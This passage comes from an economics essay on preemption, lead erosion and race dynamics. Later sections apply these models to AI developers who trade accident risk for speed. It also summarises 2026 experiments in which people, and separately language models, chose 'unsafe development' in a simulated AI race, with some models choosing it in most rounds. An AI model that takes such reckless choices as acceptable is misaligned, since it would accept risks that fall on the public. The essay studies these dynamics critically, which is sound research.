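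A stronger leader can therefore delay the first adoption. As A's starting price falls from 200 to 142, the first adoption moves from year 9.2 to about year 10.5. It comes earlier again only if the price falls below 142.

B gets 2 in every row, so A keeps all the gains from its advantage and rents are no longer equal. With identical firms, either could lead, but Pawlina and Kort show that the low-cost firm adopts first even if its cost advantage is tiny, unless both adopt together. Steg proves a more general version in which profits can change unpredictably, and describes the stronger firm as acting like a monopolist with a deadline.

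A firm can also gain from having a higher cost than its rival. In the variant where each firm earns 2 a year from an older product until its rival gets the machine, equal firms race until one adopts in year 6.9, and each gets 12. If B's machine costs 10% more than A's, A can wait until year 8.1. B then keeps its old income for another 1.2 years, which more than covers the extra cost of its machine, so its payoff rises from 12 to 12.9. A's payoff rises to 17.6.

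A cost gap can have the opposite effect on firms that were waiting together. In an earlier example, two firms could both wait until year 23.0 and get 102 each, because if either adopted sooner, the other would soon follow. By Pawlina and Kort's formula, they can keep waiting together only while B's machine costs less than about 9% more than A's. With a gap of 10%, B would follow late enough that A would gain by adopting first. B can foresee this, and the resulting race brings the first adoption forward to year 13.6. A gets 100.7 and B gets 98.9, so the increase in B's cost leaves A worse off too.

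Pawlina and Kort conclude that if adoption is cheap compared with what customers gain from it, society may do better to subsidize only the likely leader than to treat the firms equally, because a firm that expects a temporary monopoly adopts earlier. In one of their numerical examples, a subsidy that removes a 20% cost disadvantage is worth $7.1 million today, but a firm would bid $10.2 million for it at auction. It would pay the extra $3.1 million to be the low-cost leader.

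When demand is unpredictable, a falling market can start a race. Steg considers a stronger firm that is in no hurry to invest because its older product still earns well. While demand is high, the weaker firm does not want to go first because the stronger one would follow at once. At somewhat lower demand, the stronger firm would take longer to follow, so the weaker firm would want to go first. Because the stronger firm can foresee demand falling into that range, it often invests much earlier than it would without the threat of preemption. This cannot happen in the running example, where conditions for adoption only improve.

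The stronger firm does not always want to lead. In *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, Katz and Shapiro (1987) study firms that can benefit from a rival's discovery by copying or licensing it. They find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but major ones only if imitation is difficult.

### Head starts in research

In the adoption game, a small advantage relieves only part of the pressure from a rival. In a patent race, it can remove all of it. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, for example, a late starter that cannot overtake drops out at once. The games differ because B can remain a threat without spending anything until it buys a machine, while a firm in a research race must keep spending to stay in it.

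Fudenberg and colleagues also studied what happens when the firm behind can overtake, which they call leapfrogging. In one of their models, an invention takes a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can take one step, take two steps at more than double the cost, or stop. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends.

Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5, and two steps in one period cost 12. A firm working alone on an invention ten steps away would take one step at a time and earn 50. If two firms are level at that distance, they race so hard that each can expect to earn nothing. If one has ten steps left and the other has eleven, the second firm quits at once, so a one-step lead earns the first firm the full 50.

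Close to the finish, a firm one step behind does not always quit. Suppose the leader has three steps left and the follower four. If the follower takes two steps while the leader takes one, they draw level, and each position is then worth 38. The follower cannot do this reliably, because a leader that expected it would also take two steps. In equilibrium, the follower quits about 96% of the time, and the leader takes two steps about 68% of the time in case the follower stays in. A firm two steps behind always quits.

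A more valuable patent makes firms that are level or one step apart compete harder, but it does nothing for a firm that is two steps behind. Faster news about rivals reduces competition. If firms learned of each other's progress twice as often, the follower would quit at half the lag, and with instant news it would quit at any lag. Fudenberg and colleagues warn against taking this literally, since with enough uncertainty and a long enough delay in the news, more than one firm could expect a profit.

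Luck can also produce leapfrogging. In another of their models, firms have to make a preliminary discovery and then turn it into a patentable design. The firm with less experience may happen to make the discovery first, and the firm that started ahead may then give up. This possibility keeps both in the race for a time, even though there is not enough profit for both to finish.

Later work let firms vary their effort as the gap between them changed. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found that in a two-stage race the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder if the follower catches up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) added uncertainty about how difficult the project is. A rival's success at an intermediate stage then lowers a firm's chance of winning, but it is also evidence that the project can be done, which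 may encourage the firm to continue.

### Erosion and preemption

In these models, the leader's haste depends on what its rival may do. A leader may also hurry because it expects its advantage to fade whatever the rival intends, as know-how leaks, employees change jobs, and cheaper substitutes appear. A firm facing this lead erosion has a decision problem with no opponent. Preemption is a game because the rival chooses its own adoption date in response to the leader's. Reinganum similarly distinguished game-theoretic from decision-theoretic treatments in earlier research on invention under rivalry.

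To see the effect of erosion alone, suppose that only one firm in the running example can buy the machine, and that its opportunity to buy may close for good, at a rate of 10% a year. If it has bought by then, it keeps its 10 a year forever, and otherwise it gets nothing. The firm now buys at a price of 67 in year 11.0, instead of at 50 in year 13.9. The risk of losing the opportunity works like a higher interest rate. Steg uses the same equivalence for the chance of success in Weeds's model of research competition.

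Erosion makes the firm buy sooner here only because buying protects the firm against it. If a substitute could instead appear at the same rate and end the profits whether or not the firm had bought, the firm would wait until the price was 33, in year 17.9. It would expect fewer years of profit from the machine, and waiting might spare it a purchase that would soon be worthless. Anyone who argues that a shrinking lead calls for speed therefore has to explain what acting early would secure.

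Erosion and preemption often occur together, and Bobtcheff and Mariotti's model can be used to measure each. In the version discussed earlier, a rival becomes able to buy at a rate of 10% a year and the first buyer takes everything. If the rival always bought as soon as it could, a firm able to buy from the start would face only erosion and would buy in year 11.0. But the rival can also choose when to buy, so purchases begin in year 7.8. Erosion accounts for the 2.9 years between year 13.9 and year 11.0, and preemption for up to 3.2 years more.

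A useful test is whether a promise about timing would help. In the running example, if A can bind itself to year 13.9, B has no reason to go earlier and A can wait. If a firm is losing its advantage because staff are leaving, no promise about dates will stop the loss, and the firm would have to slow the loss itself. Some cases are harder to classify. A rival that is already working at full speed erodes the lead at a rate the leader can treat as given. But if the rival would speed up when the leader hesitates, or slow down when the leader slows down, the leader is in a game.

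### How much risk a leader accepts

In the running example, a firm that hurries pays a higher price. For a developer of risky technology, such as an AI system, haste may instead cause an accident. The following model only illustrates how the erosion of a lead affects the choice of whether to hurry.

A developer is ahead of its rivals and can deploy its system at any time. If it deploys now, it causes an accident with probability p. Safety work reduces p at a proportional rate of s per year. The lead ends at a hazard rate h, whatever the developer does. Deploying successfully while ahead is worth V to the developer, losing the lead before deploying is worth W < V, and causing an accident is worth 0.

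Waiting a little longer reduces the accident probability, which is worth s × p × V per year. It also risks losing the lead, which costs the difference between deploying now and being overtaken, h × ((1 − p)V − W) per year. Early on, p is high and waiting is worth more. As p falls, the benefit of waiting shrinks and its cost grows. The developer deploys when the two are equal, which happens when the accident probability has fallen to

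p = h/(s + h) × (1 − W/V)

The first factor compares how fast the lead is disappearing with how fast the system is getting safer. The second is the share of the prize the developer would lose if overtaken. The table assumes that the accident probability starts at 80% and that safety work reduces it at a rate of 0.5 a year, so it halves about every 17 months.

| Rate at which the lead ends, per year | Value of losing the lead | Developer deploys when the accident probability is | Time until then | Chance that the lead lasts that long |
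|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.9 years | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.8V | 10% | 4.2 years | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 17% | 3.1 years | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.8V | 3% | 6.4 years | 53% |

A rate of 0.5 means that the lead lasts two years on average, and a rate of 0.1 means ten years. These rates are not estimates of how long leads in AI last. A developer with a two-year lead that would lose the whole prize if overtaken accepts a 50% chance of an accident. If it would lose only a fifth of the prize, it waits for the chance of an accident to fall to 10%, even though it will probably be overtaken before then. In these figures, the size of the loss matters as much as how soon the developer expects to be overtaken.

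The developer in this model chooses correctly by its own standard, but it counts only its own losses. If an accident also caused other people losses of nine times V, and V and W measured everything else that mattered to society, the socially best thresholds would be a tenth of those in the table. Deploying at 50% would then be premature for society, even if no rival reacted.

The formula leaves out discounting. With an interest rate r, the threshold becomes

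p = (h + r − h × W/V)/(s + h + r)

At an interest rate of 10%, the figure in the second row of the table rises from 10% to 18%, and the figure in the last row rises from 3% to 17%. A developer with no fear of losing its lead would also deploy at about 17%, so nearly all the haste in the last row comes from impatience, and slowing the erosion of the lead would barely reduce it.

It also leaves out a rival that responds. Suppose, ignoring interest, that the rival's system is equally risky at every date, that an accident harms only the firm that causes it, and that whoever does not deploy first gets W. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's race, each developer tries to go just before the other until deploying first is worth no more than W, which happens at

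p = 1 − W/V

With W = 0.8V, the first developer in a race deploys when the accident probability is 20%, compared with 10% under erosion at a rate of 0.5. With W = 0, racing developers would deploy at any risk short of certain disaster. The erosion formula is the race formula multiplied by a factor below 1, so erosion alone produces nearly the same outcome as a race only when the lead is about to vanish.

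Here too, the leader is under less pressure to deploy early when its rival is further behind. If the rival's accident probability is always twice the leader's, the rival would deploy when its probability has fallen to 20%. The leader can wait until just before then, when its own probability is about 10%.

The third omission is accidents that the rival causes. Suppose that W = 0.8V, the rate of erosion is 0.5, and the developer believes that a rival that overtook it would have a 50% chance of an accident that ruined them both. Losing the lead is then worth only 0.4V, and the developer will accept an accident probability of up to 30% when it deploys, instead of 10%.

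However, this reasoning assumes that deploying first prevents the rival's accident. If the rival will deploy anyway, the developer faces the same danger even after a successful deployment, and V falls by half along with W. Their ratio is again 0.8, and the threshold returns to 10%. A developer that argues for speed because its rivals are careless needs a reason to think that its own deployment would stop them or make them safer.

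### Using weapons before losing them

Military strategists call a similar kind of haste "use it or lose it." A country whose missiles could be destroyed on the ground has a reason to launch them on an uncertain warning. Writers on international relations distinguish preemptive war, which a country starts because it expects an attack at any moment, from preventive war, which it starts because it expects its rival to grow stronger. The first motive resembles the race in an adoption game, and the second resembles a firm's expectation that its lead will erode.

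Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side fears what the other fears, and whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their situation. For example, suppose each of two countries has a 10% chance of attacking unprovoked, and each percentage point in the other's chance of attacking adds half a point to its own. The 10% becomes 15%, then 17.5%, and settles at 20%. If each point added a full point instead, the chance would rise until attack was certain.

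A numerical example also shows why a country might start a preventive war. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The stronger country would win today with a probability of 70%, so fighting now is worth 60 to it. In ten years the sides will be even and a peaceful division will give it about 50, so it does better to fight now. Both countries would prefer a lasting settlement that gave the stronger one 65, since the weaker one would keep 35 instead of the 20 it could expect from a war. But the weaker country cannot easily commit to respecting the settlement once it has caught up. In the accident model, a settlement that both sides trusted would raise W.

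Schelling's remedy for the fear of surprise attack was to protect the weapons. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at an alarm. A passage on accidental war reproduced by the blog Isegoria adds that a secure force calms both sides, because an enemy that trusts the other side to stay calm has less reason to be jumpy itself.

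This can reverse the usual argument for having fewer weapons, as Schelling (1980) pointed out for missiles in *The strategy of conflict*. Suppose a missile destroys the enemy missile it is aimed at four times out of five, and a country needs 20 surviving missiles to retaliate convincingly. If a treaty allows each side 50, a surprise attack leaves the victim with 10, so striking first is tempting. If it allows 200, the victim has 40 left and the attacker can expect retaliation.

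A standoff between two countries that fear surprise attack differs from an adoption game in what each side wants. The countries would usually both prefer that nobody strike, so neither would have a reason to attack if each could be sure of the other's restraint. Their situation resembles that of the firms that wait together until year 23.0. In the running example, reassurance does not help. A firm certain that its rival would wait until year 23.0 would buy in year 13.9, because it wants the machine and gains from having it alone.

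A first strike is also meant to destroy the other side's ability to respond, while a firm that adopts first leaves its rival free to follow. B ends with 2 whether A adopts first in year 9.2 or year 13.9, and A cannot reduce that payoff. A firm that wrongly believes its rival is about to buy pays too much for a machine it would have bought a few years later, whereas a country that launches on a false alarm starts a war nobody had planned.

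## What data and experiments show about adopting early

In the running example, readers can calculate how much earlier a rival makes a firm adopt, because every price and profit is given. A real firm adopts only once, so if it has rivals, nobody sees the date it would have chosen alone. Researchers have to infer that date from a model unless they can observe it, as in a laboratory, where the same people can play with and without rivals.

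### Investors in a laboratory

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) ran an experiment in which three investors compete for one opportunity. Its value changes at random but tends to rise, and the opportunity may vanish at any moment. The first to invest gets the current value minus a private cost, and the other two get nothing. Because nobody can invest after the first investor, the experiment tests whether the threat of being beaten makes people hurry, but not whether leaders and followers end up with equal payoffs.

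In their 2008 working paper, Anderson and colleagues report an experiment with 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student watched a line showing the investment's value, which started at 50 and rose or fell by 3% every fifth of a second, and pressed the space bar to invest. Each period, students drew new costs between 50 and 80 and saw only their own. They played 10 periods alone, then 25 in groups of three that changed every period (600 groups in all), then 10 more alone. They learned what their rivals had done only when a period ended. The opportunity lasted about half a minute on average in a "low" setting and just over a minute in a "high" setting, where waiting was worth more.

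Under the real-options formula, an investor without rivals should wait until the value is 1.5 times the cost in the low setting and 1.8 times in the high one. With two rivals, holding out for a higher value also raises the chance that someone else invests first. Anderson and colleagues show that if delay had no other drawback, the problem would be the same as bidding in a first-price auction, where a bidder who wants a bigger profit is more likely to lose. Each investor's threshold for investing would then be two thirds of their own cost plus one third of 80, the highest possible cost. In the experiment, where the opportunity can vanish, the threshold is slightly lower.

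| | Value at which an investor with a cost of 65 should invest | Median value at which students invested |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, low setting | 97.5 | about 80 |
| Alone, high setting | 117 | about 87 |
| Two rivals, low setting | 69.5 | 66 or 67 |
| Two rivals, high setting | 69.5 | 66 or 67 |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the medians cover students with all costs. When Anderson and colleagues used the actual costs, investment in groups was close to the prediction and only slightly more spread out. Students who played alone mostly invested well below the predicted values. The setting made no significant difference in groups. The theory predicts this, because an investor with two rivals never waits long enough to benefit from a longer-lasting opportunity.

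Competition lowered the median by about 13 points in the low setting and 20 in the high one, roughly half of what the theory predicts for a cost of 65. The effect was smaller than predicted because the students invested too early even without rivals. A researcher who saw only the groups and compared them with a perfectly patient investor would have blamed rivalry for all of the early investment.

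The student with the lowest cost invested first about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost less than 5% of the time. When the student with the middle cost invested before the one with the lowest, their costs were usually close. The median difference was 2.5, compared with an average of 7.5 between two such draws. This fits the result that the low-cost firm invests first.

The evidence is weaker on how much profit people hold out for. In equilibrium, an investor's markup (the threshold minus the cost) falls by about a third of any increase in cost. Students seemed to use roughly the same markup whatever their cost, although their choices looked closer to the prediction when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to those with more money at stake. In simulations, the equilibrium strategy earned less than one cent more per period than the best constant markup, so students had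 little reason to find the more complicated rule.

The students also became hastier with practice. Over the 25 periods, the fitted average markup fell from about 7 to 4.4 in the low setting and from about 8 to 2.7 in the high setting. A constant markup of 7.5 would have earned the most against the choices people actually made. Experience seems to have moved the students away from the most profitable plan, though their average earnings stayed close to the equilibrium level.

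### Hospitals and disk drives

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate what firms would have done without competition. Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, did this for American hospitals buying magnetic resonance imaging scanners. He modeled the purchases as a timing game and inferred profits and costs from differences in when hospitals adopted, how many competitors they had and how much demand they faced. He then used the model to separate two effects of competition, business stealing and preemption. Competition substantially changed adoption dates and the hospitals' combined payoffs. Most of the change came from business stealing, while preemption accounted for a significant but small share.

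Business stealing, which here means taking patients from neighboring hospitals, and preemption both lead hospitals to buy sooner. Business stealing would do so even if each hospital had fixed its purchase date years ahead, while preemption speeds up purchases further only if hospitals can watch one another. We can separate the two effects in the market that illustrated Reinganum's assumptions, where a new process cuts the cost of a unit from 4 to 1. Without the new process, the two firms' combined profits would be worth 80 today.

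| | First adoption | Second adoption | Combined profits, present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two firms act as one | Year 14.9 | Year 36.9 | 90 |
| Each commits to its own best date | Year 12.0 | Year 16.1 | 83 |
| Each can watch the other and respond | Year 6.0 | Year 16.1 | 63 |

Business stealing moves the firms from the first row to the second, and preemption moves them from the second to the third. Business stealing brings the two adoptions forward by almost 24 years in total, compared with 6 for preemption, but preemption costs the firms 20 in profits, compared with 7 for business stealing. A study that reports only dates can therefore mislead readers about the waste, and vice versa.

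Schmidt-Dengler found that business stealing dominated on both measures, so the hospitals seem to have been under less pressure to be first than these two firms. One possible reason is that the hospitals differed from one another, since a weaker rival exerts less pressure. His result also depends on how well the model captures the profits a hospital expected from a scanner. Those profits also depended on factors unrelated to rival hospitals. *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* finds that hospitals adopted MRI more slowly between 1983 and 1993 in markets where a larger share of patients belonged to health maintenance organizations, insurers that limit the care they pay for.

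Hospitals and clinics in Japan can buy MRI scanners freely. Simulations in *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* suggest that business stealing leads to too many scanners, and that a tax on buying them would raise welfare substantially.

A firm has less reason to adopt early when the new product would also take sales from its own older products. In the working paper *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) studied makers of hard disk drives over five generations, as disks shrank from 14 inches to 2.5. Only about half of the established firms ever produced the next generation, and those that did were about two years later than the newcomers.

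The established firms had reason to adopt early because they could introduce the new drives at a lower cost than newcomers could, and because they had more to lose from a crowded market, which gave them a strong motive to preempt. But a new drive would take sales from the old drives they were already making, which economists call cannibalization. In the running example, suppose an established firm earns 6 a year from an old product that the new machine would replace. Adoption raises its profit by only 4 a year, so without rivals it would wait until year 23.0, while a newcomer with nothing to replace would buy in year 13.9.

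Igami built a model containing all three motives and estimated it for the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, using trade reports from 1981 to 1998. He first estimated how readily buyers switched between old and new drives, then each firm's profit with any given number of competitors. From these estimates and the dates when firms introduced the new drive, he inferred how much introducing it cost them. He then simulated the industry again with firms that ignored one of the motives. Cannibalization explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between established firms and newcomers.

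A strong motive to preempt therefore need not produce early adoption. Slowness is also poor evidence that a firm is badly run, since Igami suggests that cannibalization may explain much of what researchers had taken for organizational inertia. The estimate comes from one industry and assumes that firms forecast its future correctly on average. In his simulations, broad patents sometimes improved welfare because they saved money by preventing excess entry, not because they encouraged innovation.

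### Haste and quality among scientists

Haste costs money in the hospital and disk-drive studies, and among scientists it can also lower the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists get more credit for publishing a structure first, and they usually cannot see how far their rivals have got. Working longer on a structure improves it but makes it more likely that someone else will publish first.

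Researchers can measure this tradeoff with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. It records when teams worked on the same protein and scores each structure on objective measures such as resolution, the fineness of detail that the experimental data can show. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive, and called this prediction the structure's potential. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

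High-potential structures were 4 percentage points more likely to be part of a race, an increase of 60%. Scientists completed them more than two months faster, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

This comparison does not by itself prove that competition was the cause, because important proteins may be harder to solve. Hill and Stein controlled for complexity and found that doing so made little difference. They also compared these scientists with federally funded structural-genomics researchers, whose mission is to deposit a wide variety of structures. Only about 20% of that group's structures appear in journals, against more than 80% of the others, so they have less reason to race. If difficulty explained the low quality, it should have affected both groups alike, but quality fell more steeply with potential among the scientists who compete to publish.

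Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed their project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. Random assignment rules out the possibility that competitive projects were different to begin with, but the survey measured what researchers expected to do rather than what they did.

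Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. The main cost was this repeated work, since improving a structure usually takes an entirely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or about 19,000 to 55,000 repeats at $120,000 each. A wider range of assumptions about the price of an experiment gives $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. They use structural-genomics researchers as the benchmark, because their behavior approximates that of a planner who cares about knowledge and not about who produces it. By that standard the rushed structures were premature, although the public did get them sooner.

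Scientists may also rush more than the rewards justify. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and that these races were not winner-take-all, although winners received more attention. Scientists fear a bigger loss. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business school. Overestimating the loss can lead people to take much larger risks. In the accident race of the previous section, developers deployed at a 20% risk of an accident if losing the race was worth 80% of winning it. If they wrongly believed that losing was worth only 50%, they would deploy at a 50% risk.

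### People and language models in an AI race

Two studies from 2026 used games about AI to examine the choice between speed and safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

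Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules give a large reward for a small lead. Two players who always chose safe would each get 59 after nine rounds. If one chose unsafe once and the other did not react, that player would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. The chance of a setback would be 10% even under the highest maximum risk, so the player's expected payoff would be 99. Getting slightly ahead of a rival is profitable here for much the same reason as in Fudenberg and Tirole's race.

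The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The rules may partly explain the first result, since a single unsafe round carries a risk of about 10% under the higher maximum and 7% under the lower one.

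Fernández Domingos and Han also found other patterns in the choices of 338 players, the clearest being that players responded to each other. In the fitted model, when a player had just chosen safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, being ahead slightly raised the fitted odds of choosing unsafe again.

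Players could also be choosing unsafe for the money, not only from fear of falling behind. A player who cannot catch up faces no setback and earns more in every round by choosing unsafe, so one who cares only about money should do so. An AI company that fell behind, however, would still suffer if its own system caused an accident.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the risk, not the competition. Every player had a rival, so their experiment cannot show that competition made people act less safely. Anderson and colleagues could measure that effect because their students also played alone. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their later findings are associations, because each player's choices depend on the whole history of the race. Their conclusion that policy should reduce competitive pressure is plausible but goes beyond what they tested.

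In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds. The team includes both Fernández Domingos and Han.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

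GPT-5.4-nano and the human players have nearly the same average, but Pham and colleagues found that the average is a poor guide to how they play. Some people followed each of the patterns the researchers identified, whereas most models kept to a few. Falling behind also had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

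It is also unclear whether a model understands the game it is playing. Pham and colleagues tested this on an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a choice would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each choice raised its share of unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. In another test, the share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the same game. A plausible sequence of moves is therefore not evidence of strategic reasoning, though these results do not show that the seven models were equally confused.

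Researchers can use games like these to test whether particular incentives are enough to make people hurry, and can change one rule at a time to find out which rule matters. The games cannot show whether a company faces those incentives. Both assume that a tiny lead wins the entire prize and that an accident harms only the player who causes it. The people in the first game earned small sums and decided alone within minutes, while a company's decision involves engineers, lawyers and a board, and its consequences last for years. Using language models to play companies adds another doubt, because their choices can change with the wording of the prompt even when the incentives stay the same.

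### Early adoption without preemption

A town with two hospitals may get a scanner earlier than a town with one because it is larger, even without preemption. Suppose the first scanner arrives in year 13.9 in a town with one hospital and in year 9.2 in a town with two. These are the running example's dates for a lone firm and for a race. But the town with two hospitals is probably larger. If a scanner there would earn its first owner 16 a year instead of 10, a hospital with no fear of being beaten would also buy in year 9.2, when 20% of the price has fallen to 16.

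An economist who knew the hospital's profits could rule out this explanation. If a firm buys at a price of 80 to earn 10 a year, when waiting another year would save it 16, it must have some reason to hurry. The reason could be a rival, but it could also be an opportunity that is about to close, or impatience like that of the students who played alone in the laboratory. Researchers seldom know the profits and have to infer them from a model that already makes assumptions about how firms compete.

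Hospitals may even adopt at about the same time because they help one another. Lin (2023), in *Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, found that American hospitals' decisions to adopt electronic medical records reinforced each other. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler showed that preemption can also produce clusters of adopters, so a cluster is weak evidence for either explanation.

A more convincing test looks for a pattern that preemption would produce and the other explanations would not. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* does this for American drive-in movie theaters between 1945 and 1957. In a small town, an owner could be fairly sure that no second theater would ever open, while in a large one, others would open whatever the first owner did. An early opening could keep a rival out only in mid-sized towns. If owners opened early simply because demand was high, early openings should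 have become steadily more common as towns got larger. They did not, and the pattern across a large number of markets matched what deterrence predicts. A model estimated on the same data indicates that strategic motives can increase early entry. The test depends on having many separate local markets of different sizes, which an industry with a few firms competing worldwide does not have.

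## Models of racing under a shared risk of disaster

In the running example, only the leader is harmed by adopting too early, but a disaster caused by an AI system could ruin the rival too. The race in the adoption game ended because the leader alone bore that harm, so a shared risk changes the result.

The earlier race between two AI developers shows why. Deploying first safely was worth 100 and coming second was worth 80. When an accident harmed only the developer that caused it, the race ended at a 20% risk. If an accident ruins both, the second developer also loses everything one time in five at that risk, so going second is worth only 64, while going first is still worth 80. Going first is better at any risk short of certain disaster, and even at an 80% risk it is worth 20 against 16. Each developer therefore tries to move slightly before the other, and one of them deploys at the start,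 however dangerous the system is.

Both would do better by waiting until the risk had fallen to 10%, when each would get 81 on average. The shared risk of disaster therefore makes the race worse and gives the racers more reason to call it off. They cannot do so in this simple version, because the first deployment settles the outcome and neither racer can respond to the other's restraint by holding back in turn. Models of AI racing differ mainly in whether a firm can see what its rival does and respond.

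### Races decided in one move

The formal study of such races begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report published as a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information also increases the danger. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to take the lead.

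*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest would lead two states to hold back from racing. Each state either pauses or races toward superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

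Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. Their formulas then give each state these expected payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
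|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. When C is 5, a state races only if it expects its rival to race, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. When C is 10, each state pauses even if the other races. The boundaries between these three cases lie at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, because a smaller prize justifies less risk of disaster.

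Unequal states can make different choices. Suppose one would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger state pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the weaker one races because racing gives it the best chance of winning.

In this model, one state still wins when both pause, but with no risk, so a moratorium amounts to developing superintelligence with perfect safety. A ban that left neither state with the technology would have different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues also cite polls, open letters and new government institutes as signs that states increasingly fear losing control, but this evidence does not show that any government puts C above the boundary. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition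 on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each develop a technology at full speed until they choose to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart, but it keeps earning from what it has built. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk of disaster at any moment depends on how advanced the leading technology is and disappears once both firms stop, as if the disaster would strike when the technology reached some unknown level.

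As an invented example, suppose development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10% a year. The hazard of disaster starts at 2% a year and grows at a rate of 50% a year. A firm whose rival had already stopped would continue until the hazard reached 20%, in year 4.6, because until then its profit grows at a higher rate than the hazard of losing it.

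With perfect observation, the technology goes no further than this in any equilibrium. If both firms were still active in year 4.6, either could stop, knowing that the other would see it. The other firm, now alone, would stop at once because the hazard would already exceed what it could gain, so the first firm would lose nothing by stopping first.

Competing firms still develop the technology for too long. If they could agree on a common stopping date, they would take into account the damage each does to the other's profit. Developing together raises their profits at a net rate of only 10%, so they would stop in year 3.2, when the hazard reaches 10%. The chance of a disaster by then is 15%, compared with 30% by year 4.6, when they stop under competition.

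In this example the firms always stop in year 4.6, but in general Fudenberg and Koh establish a range of stopping dates. The upper limit is when a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. The lower limit is when a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The limits differ when a rival's progress makes a firm's own progress more valuable. In one of their examples, where firms cut production costs and compete on quantity, the limits are 0.51 and 0.59 on the model's clock.

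In the running example, observation started the race. Here, it lets a firm's restraint produce restraint in its rival.

### Slow news and distrust

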